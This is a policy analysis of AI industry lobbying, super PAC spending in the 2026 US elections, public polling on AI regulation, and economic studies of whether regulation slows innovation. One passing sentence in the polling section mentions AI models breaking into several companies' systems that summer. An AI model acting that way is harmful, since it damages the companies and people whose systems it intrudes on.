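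This method counts someone who mentioned AI once the same as someone who worked on nothing else. It also misses a company that described its data-centre lobbying as "energy infrastructure". Most of the activity came from organisations outside the traditional technology industry, such as hospitals, retailers and film companies, many of which probably had no view on frontier safety.

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. It must name its donors and report what it spends for or against each candidate. But a donor can be a group that keeps its own donors secret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls this "dark money". The largest AI super PAC network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading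 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Some of the most valuable access involves little or no reportable spending. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen received seats on a White House advisory council on AI. Lobbying totals also do not show the phone calls that delayed President Trump's AI order in May 2026.

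### The lobbying totals

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | Nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% |

The Anthropic figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* and the rest from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*.

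Meta spent more than four times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Meta also lobbies on child safety, privacy and competition, and it doesn't have to report how much of its $26 million went to lobbying on AI. The two specialist AI companies are newer to Washington. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023. Anthropic spent only $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

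Both companies' lobbying spending grew quickly after that. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). In the second quarter it spent $1.97 million, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Meta still led the large technology companies in the third quarter with $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

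### The two campaign networks

The AI super PACs copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. A group raises a very large sum, supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks a few unfriendly ones to deter other politicians from opposing the industry.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network supports Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

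Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go towards elections, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Meta paid for separate super PACs, which had $65 million by early 2026 (Sludge, *AI Boom on K Street*, 2026).

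AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Sataua cites. That total includes Public First's money, so not all of it was spent against regulation. The Campaign Legal Center puts donations from AI companies and their leaders at more than $180 million, and not all of that money went to opposing regulation either.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
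|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), together with a group that supports data centres | None listed | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
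| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |

Graham's opponent attacked her over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the election as a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, including Public First's own candidate in Florida. Democrats won both chambers that year, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than which AI group had paid for the advertisements.

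Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The race in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future made him its main target, and Public First spent almost twice as much to defend him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. The two AI networks supplied more than $21 million of that, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries.

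Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have kept the author of a frontier AI law out of Congress, but it didn't get an opponent of regulation in his place. Public First lost despite having more money. Many voters presumably chose between the two men for reasons unrelated to AI.

The network may have cared less about the seat than about what other legislators would conclude. A state senator considering sponsoring a safety bill now knows that it could attract $8 million in hostile advertising, and that a rival network might spend $15 million in response. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is the opposite of what a deterrent should do. However, campaign filings would not show whether some legislators quietly decided against sponsoring a bill.

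### How companies influence policy, according to people who watched them

Much of the industry's influence takes place in private, so one way to study it is to interview people close to policymaking. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from American think tanks, advocacy organisations and a foundation, and four policy experts in Europe and Britain. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

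The researchers showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and access to computing |
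| Information management | 9 | Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical expertise or famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing press coverage |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. They may matter more now, because the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. Agenda-setting, the most common answer, costs relatively little and barely shows up in spending records. One interviewee described companies regularly telling policymakers that the country had to avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Officials later made the same argument, although they could have reached it on their own.

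These numbers show how many interviews mentioned each channel, not how much it changed policy. The table of channels may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about companies getting weak rules or none than about large developers using strict rules to shut out competitors, which only three interviews discussed. One expert said regulatory barriers don't matter much when a training run costs a billion dollars.

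*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed news articles published around large AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The study helps describe the methods companies use, but it can't measure whether those methods worked. There seems to be no published study that connects AI lobbying to changes in the text of federal bills or to members' votes.

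### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI's position moved furthest. In May 2023 Altman supported a licensing agency. By March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, the company was asking for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its 2 June plan for a federal law, proposed binding duties again, but not licensing.

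Under the 2026 plan, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an auditor every year. Once CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Congress would then override state laws covering the same frontier risks.

CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. If CAISI concluded that the safeguards on our imagined company's flaw-finding model were inadequate, the company would have to publish this finding and explain its response, but it could still release the model on day 30.

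In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objected that Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them. Khan also noted that the compulsory evaluation would be limited by CAISI's capacity to finish its work on time.

Anthropic moved towards supporting stricter rules. In July 2025 it proposed a transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and would make it illegal to lie about following them. On 10 June 2026 it published a plan, modelled on aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In Hashim's view, the draft bill Anthropic offered lawmakers that autumn was weaker.

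Companies can request regulation for several reasons. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices made law, because this costs it little and forces competitors to match them. OpenAI's plan fits this description fairly well, since it takes its core duties from three state laws that OpenAI would have to follow anyway. But Anthropic proposed that officials be able to take its products off the market, which a company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to do.

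### The warnings of September 2026

In September Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development as well as rules. On 15 September PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". The main result that month was the voluntary accord rather than a law.

Part of the reason is that the warnings came without an agreed bill for Congress to pass. Anthropic's plan would let the government block releases, but OpenAI's would not. Many Democrats and safety groups also opposed OpenAI's proposal to override state laws on frontier AI. Each company could sincerely want legislation and still prefer no law to the other's version.

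The companies also had a credibility problem. Brockman was one of the biggest donors to a network that wanted light regulation, while Altman asked for more government involvement. Brockman gave the money personally, and the two positions overlap on a national standard, but a sceptical member of Congress could reasonably wonder which position OpenAI would defend in a negotiation. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

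### Why the industry disagrees with itself

It can be misleading to talk about what "the AI industry" wants, because safety rules affect different businesses differently.

Frontier developers would bear most of the duties, but they already do some of the required work. They also have the most to lose if a competitor's accident turns the public against AI. A predictable federal law could suit them better than the informal control of 2026, especially if it replaced state laws.

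Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in many young companies and profit when a few of them grow very large. A rule that OpenAI could easily afford to follow might delay a start-up or make it less attractive to buyers. In 2023 Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would donate to candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy".

**Chipmakers** sell to almost everyone who trains models, so a general slowdown in AI development would reduce their sales. They also disagree with some of their customers about chip exports to China. In its plan, OpenAI asks for stronger export controls on advanced chips, which would protect the American lead but shrink Nvidia's market.

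Open-weight developers let people download their models, so the developers can't update or shut down every copy. Meta has released many models this way, which gives it a reason to oppose rules that assume developers can control their models after release.

These groups overlap. Google, for example, develops frontier models, designs chips and publishes some smaller models for download. But the differences between them help explain why the industry financed both sides of the same primary.

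### Did the industry capture federal policy?

Wei and colleagues say that regulatory capture has occurred only if a policy harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. People who support light-touch policy on its merits would deny that it harms the public interest, but the claim that industry influence caused it can be compared with what happened.

Industry influence best explains some events, such as the delay to Trump's May order. It also helps explain why the White House and congressional leaders kept trying to override state AI laws after the Senate had rejected the idea. Andreessen Horowitz and much of the technology industry wanted one national standard, although many Republicans favoured one anyway.

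Other facts are harder to reconcile with capture:

- Officials' preference for light rules is older than OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying.
- OpenAI and Anthropic asked for compulsory government testing in 2026, and Congress didn't pass it.
- Anthropic greatly increased its lobbying, but the Pentagon still labelled it a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department restricted two of its models.
- Congress also failed to pass things that companies wanted, including the override of state laws, waivers from federal rules and protection from lawsuits.

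Stopping a safety bill may take only one committee chair who is willing to ignore it, while enacting preemption requires getting a bill through every stage. The industry could therefore fail to get the laws it wanted and still be able to block those it disliked, which weakens the last point. But there is no public evidence that a company persuaded a chair or party leader to shelve a particular frontier safety bill.

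Tanglis and O'Grady go further and conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data show that lobbying rose while Congress failed to act, but the causation could also run the other way, since companies hire more lobbyists when they expect legislation. In POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a critic of the industry, said that companies were spending so much because Americans were demanding regulation.

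Campaign money raises a similar problem, because donors look for politicians who already agree with them. Suppose 40 of 100 members of Congress in safe seats oppose safety duties, and a super PAC supports 20 of those 40. When a safety bill comes up, all 20 vote against it, as do 20 of the other 80 members. Members who received money are four times as likely to oppose the bill as those who didn't (100% compared with 25%), even though the money didn't change any votes.

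Leading the Future prefers safe seats, so its money can't have decided many of those elections. It may have bought gratitude and easier access, or helped an ally gain standing in the party, but a list of donations and votes can't distinguish these effects from existing agreement. Better evidence would be members changing their position soon after a network began to support or threaten them, or successive drafts of a bill adopting a company's proposed wording.

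## What the public and lawmakers want

Since 2025, Americans have consistently told pollsters that they want stricter rules for AI and slower development. Most voters in both parties say they want stricter rules, so if industry money has helped to keep federal rules light, it has done so against their wishes. But very few voters choose a candidate mainly because of AI, so members of Congress have usually been able to ignore these views without losing many votes.

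### What national surveys found

In a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

Pollsters asked simpler questions in 2026. Between 17 February and 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, that was partly about their confidence in the government as a regulator. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September.

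| Survey | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% | 74% | 61% |
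| AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

These views seem to have changed little during 2026, even though AI models broke into several companies' systems that summer. In February, Pew found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in September. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in October 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, a modest rise of six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans.

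### How wording changes the answer

Republicans look much keener on regulation in Gallup's survey (79%) than in Annenberg's (53%), but the two results are compatible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that another 39% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount. People content with the current rules would tell Gallup to keep them. Gallup's result is therefore good evidence that people don't want deregulation, but weaker evidence that they want a new law.

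The prospect of slower progress doesn't seem to put many people off AI safety rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is close to the 91% who called guardrails important when the pollsters mentioned no drawback. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so many would see a slower pace as a benefit. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

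Losing ground to China is a better test of support for regulation, because few Americans would welcome it. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters could choose the careful option without accepting that China would win. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reported an April 2026 poll in which a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even when the question explicitly included falling behind China as a consequence. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

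The public also seems less committed to the AI race than politicians are. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, although officials warn that regulation would end the American lead. Another 36% thought China was ahead, and a third weren't sure.

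None of these pollsters mentioned a specific drawback of the rules, such as a cancer treatment arriving a year later. Support would probably fall if they did, and it would probably rise if they mentioned a specific disaster that the rules might prevent.

### Whom people trust to regulate

Preemption has caused much trouble in Congress, but it barely divides voters by party. Annenberg found that 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and a third had no view. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 15% preferred the states. Someone can want Washington to lead and still want California to keep its own law, so these results don't show support for preemption.

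Trust in a federal regulator depends partly on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, it was 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This is a problem for Democrats who want to let the Secretary of Commerce block models, because their own voters now have less confidence in the officials who would use that power.

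Trust in AI companies isn't much higher. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, which makes it hard to win public support for self-regulation. According to Navigator Research, people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would partly fit that description, though companies would hire them.

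### How much voters care

Just before the midterm elections, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected polls on how AI ranked against other issues. After the vote, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reported further polls.

| Poll | What it measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Single most important issue, in voters' own words | AI or data centres: under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
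| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | AI: 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| TrueDot, 29 October | Most important issue in the vote, out of 15 | Data centres: 3% | Lundry |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | AI: 1% | Mills |
| AP Voter Poll, at the election | Issues that were crucial | AI data centres: about 25% | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factors | AI and data centres: 56% | Lundry |

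Most of the difference comes from the questions, because a voter can name only one top issue but can call many issues major factors. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a major factor and 89% called the cost of living one.

In a survey paid for by OpenAI, TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points, so nearly all of the 24-point difference must come from the wording. NBC's question resembles the first version,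 which suggests that its 56% is too high.

AI has become more important to voters. Hashim and colleagues point out that it affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. In October 2026 it ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, though fewer than 1% of the voters polled put it first. By comparison, inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022.

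### Did AI decide the 2026 midterms?

Democrats won both chambers in November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Commentators disagreed about AI's role. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argued that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on the exit-poll majority. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argued that AI had not decided votes outside some local contests. Lundry called it an election about affordability, in which data centres were the part people could see and vote against.

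If AI alone made 1% of voters switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would move by two points, which could decide a close race. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about five points after running advertisements that linked his opponent to data centres. To account for that margin, AI would have had to switch 2.5% of voters. Only 1% of voters in Cygnal's poll said AI drove their vote. AI could also have mattered indirectly, by adding to anger about electricity bills, jobs or corruption, but the polls can't separate these effects.

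The clearest results came from local ballot measures on data centres. Lundry counted 47, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73% of all votes. Mills cites a separate count of 40 out of 41. But these votes are poor evidence of what people think about frontier safety. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI.

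The restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether to have data centres at all. It averaged only 51% on measures that set up a procedure without mentioning data centres, although there were just five of these. Frontier safety bills consist largely of procedures such as audits and incident reports, so they may be less popular than the general idea of regulating AI.

The election probably matters more for giving Democrats control of Congress than for any message it sent about AI. From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes for cloture, and 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. A safety bill could therefore pass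 without much Republican support, but it would still probably need Trump's signature. Hashim expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass within months, and thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign one.

### What lawmakers think

Much less is known about lawmakers' private opinions. In surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, a majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many respondents felt unprepared to make decisions about AI.

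Local policymakers' views resemble the public's, so holding office doesn't seem to make people hostile to regulation. But local policymakers don't vote on frontier safety bills, and the surveys predate most of the current arguments about frontier models. There seems to be no published survey of members of Congress with comparable questions. Wei and colleagues interviewed only two current or former congressional staffers, too few to show what Congress wants.

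Public statements are weak evidence of what voters want. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to provide them. She may be right about what voters want, but she was also promoting her own bill, and the polls suggest that most people were voting on other issues.

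### Divisions inside the parties

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) divides AI politics into six groups, two of which compete for influence among Republicans. The "Tech Right", which includes investors such as Marc Andreessen, believes regulation protects established companies and helps China. The "MAGA Populists" distrust large technology companies. In Congress, Ted Cruz's proposal to allow waivers from federal rules roughly fits the first group's views, and Josh Hawley's proposal for compulsory tests roughly fits the second's.

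In September 2026, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were unlikely allies in the growing populist backlash against AI (Janssen, 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). They agree more about what they oppose than about what should replace it. In a May survey of 1,002 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

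In an AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, and in a Pew poll, 54% said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. These add up to more than 100%, so if both figures are roughly right, some Republicans must hold both views. A Republican politician could appeal to those voters by arguing either that AI is moving too fast or that the US needs to lead.

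Democrats agree more about regulating AI but disagree about how far to go. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected the party to fracture because so many different kinds of Democrat had won. Some want to stop data centres, while others represent places that need the investment. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek discussion that a national ban would be a mistake. He also admitted he didn't think there was yet a robust set of policies to deal with workers' fears about AI.

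### Why popular rules haven't become law

A survey can show that most people want rules that Congress hasn't passed, but not why Congress hasn't passed them. Suppose 80% of voters favour safety tests and a bill requiring them dies in committee. The poll result would be the same whether members thought voters didn't care, companies had persuaded the chair, or party leaders disliked the bill and never scheduled it.

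Part of the gap may also come from the poll questions, because pollsters rarely ask people to choose between rival bills. Someone who supports "independent safety standards" could prefer the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or neither, but members of Congress have to agree on one text.

Because voters give AI low priority, members of Congress have been able to ignore the majority with little political risk, but that doesn't explain why they would choose to. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws, though there is no sign that voters there ranked AI much higher than other Americans did. When most voters aren't paying attention, legislators can pass laws as freely as they can do nothing.

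Organised interests could also help explain the gap between public opinion and policy, because a company that expects to lose money from a bill will follow it much more closely than the average voter. But the companies disagreed among themselves, and opinion surveys don't measure what lobbyists achieved.

The explanation that best fits the events of autumn 2026 is that congressional leaders control which bills get a vote. Public support for rules was high and AI was in the news, yet Republican leaders did not hold a vote on the FRONTIER Act. But this was a short period in an election year, and the dispute over state law was also delaying the bill.

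The next Congress will be a better test of what has held back the safety bills, because Democrats will control the schedule while the companies will still have their lobbyists and most voters will probably still care more about prices than about AI. If a safety bill passes both chambers quickly, that would suggest that Republican control of the agenda had been a major obstacle. If it stalls before reaching Trump, organised opposition and disagreements among the bill's supporters will look more important.

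## Economic studies of whether regulation slows innovation

Most Americans tell pollsters that they would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules. Much of the case for light-touch regulation depends on whether such rules would slow development. Economists have good evidence that some regulations reduce innovation. But the main studies are about privacy and labour laws that covered huge numbers of small businesses, so they are weaker evidence about bills that would cover a handful of AI developers.

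### Why comparing Europe and America isn't enough

Europe regulates technology companies more strictly than the United States does, and it has far fewer successful ones. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the law professor Bradford (2024) reports that European companies made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. Of the 20 largest technology companies on a 2023 Forbes list, three came from the EU and eleven from the United States.

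These counts can't isolate the effect of regulation, because Europe and America also differ in their investors, languages, immigration rules and much else. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were already very large when Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018, so that law can't explain how they grew so large. Causation could also run the other way, since a country with few large technology companies has less to lose by regulating them.

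A before-and-after study avoids some of these problems by following one market as a law takes effect. Other changes at the same time can still distort the result, so economists often subtract the change in a place without the law, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly investment deals fell by 30 in Europe after a new law and by 10 in America, which had no such law. Economists would attribute 20 of the 30 lost deals to the law, assuming Europe would otherwise have followed the American trend.

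Some laws apply only to firms above a certain size, such as 50 workers. A threshold study compares firms just below and just above that size. Firms with 48 and 52 workers in the same country face the same courts, banks and customers, so if they behave differently from what their size would predict, the law is a likely reason.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to businesses anywhere that handle the personal data of people in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Every three months they recorded which apps were available and estimated how much people used them.

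The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. Until autumn 2017, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared mostly had few users and together held only about 3.3% of the market. The apps that were never launched probably mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps if success is unpredictable, or 17.5% if developers can predict it slightly.

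The main limitation is that the economists had no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, but something else may have caused many of the exits.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) responds that the study probably overestimates the exits because it does not account for a change in Google's own rules. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began removing old apps. Apple's store had no comparable drop in apps, although the GDPR applied there too. Janßen and colleagues found that the apps that left had received fewer updates than those that stayed. They took this as a sign that developers were avoiding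 the cost of compliance, but the same pattern would appear if Google was removing neglected apps.

Google is a less likely cause of the fall in new apps, because the number entering Apple's store also halved. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law therefore probably reduced the supply of apps, but it may have caused far fewer exits than the headline figure of a third.

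### Venture investment after the same law

Jia, Jin and Wagman used US technology start-ups as a comparison group for EU ones, studying investments from January 2014 to April 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. Afterwards, EU start-ups received 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher.

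Two findings make it more likely that the law caused the fall. European and American deals had followed similar trends until the EU adopted the law in 2016. The fall was also larger, at about 31%, for start-ups that relied heavily on data, the firms a privacy law should affect most.

The 26.1% fall is relative to American deals, so European deals didn't necessarily fall by that much. If American deals had grown by 20% over the same period, for example, European deals would have fallen by only about 11%. Some investors may also have moved their money from Europe to America. Suppose each side starts with 100 deals and ten move to America. Europe would then have 18% fewer deals than America (90 compared with 110), although it lost only 10% of its deals and the worldwide total stayed the same.

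The study's main limitation is that it covers less than a year after the law took effect and counts investments instead of inventions. Investors may have hesitated only until they understood the rules. Foreign investors pulled back more than local ones (22.2% compared with 12.1%), perhaps because they knew less about how European authorities would enforce the law. Jia and colleagues also warn that it is difficult to generalise from the GDPR to other laws, even other privacy laws.

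*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) added a third comparison, between industries that depend more and less on data. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. The paper found a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds with American investors but no EU ones in data-dependent European industries. That figure covers only one kind of deal, so it doesn't measure how far total investment fell.

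The investment studies also bear on the argument about China. Jia and colleagues point out that a country may attract investment by keeping its rules lax, even if every country would be better off with strict rules everywhere. If so, evidence that strict rules drive away investment is a reason for governments to coordinate as well as to deregulate.

### French firms near 50 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) studies whether the prospect of regulation discourages firms from inventing things that would make them grow. It uses a threshold in France, where firms take on many new obligations when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

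They matched the tax records of 182,347 firms to patents from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with one dropped just below 50 employees. Above that threshold, the share rose more slowly with size than it did below, as one would expect if regulation had made growth less rewarding.

Firms just below the threshold might have been unusual for other reasons, so Aghion and colleagues ran a second test on 20,640 manufacturing exporters. They looked for increases in foreign demand that a firm could not have caused, such as growth in China's imports of a product the firm already sold there. Firms usually patented more when demand rose, but the response was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees.

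The economists then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. In the model, the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip near the threshold appears directly in the data, but the 5.7% estimate also depends on the model's assumptions.

The rules reduced minor inventions but had little effect on the patents that later inventors cited most, or on those whose text differed most from earlier patents. A firm that will pay the cost of crossing the threshold has a reason to attempt an invention big enough to justify it. When Aghion and colleagues included both kinds of invention in the model, the estimated loss was slightly smaller, at 5.3%.

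The main limitation for AI policy is that the rules studied are labour rules, which become more burdensome as a firm hires, but an AI developer can train a much larger model without hiring many people.

### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

Bradford argues that strict technology laws are not the main reason Europe fell behind. She points to four other differences:

- Europe's digital market is still divided between countries, so a company that succeeds in one may find it hard to expand into the rest.
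- Its capital markets are less developed, which leaves growing companies short of money.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure more harshly and discourage people from taking risks.
- It has done less than the United States to attract skilled immigrants.

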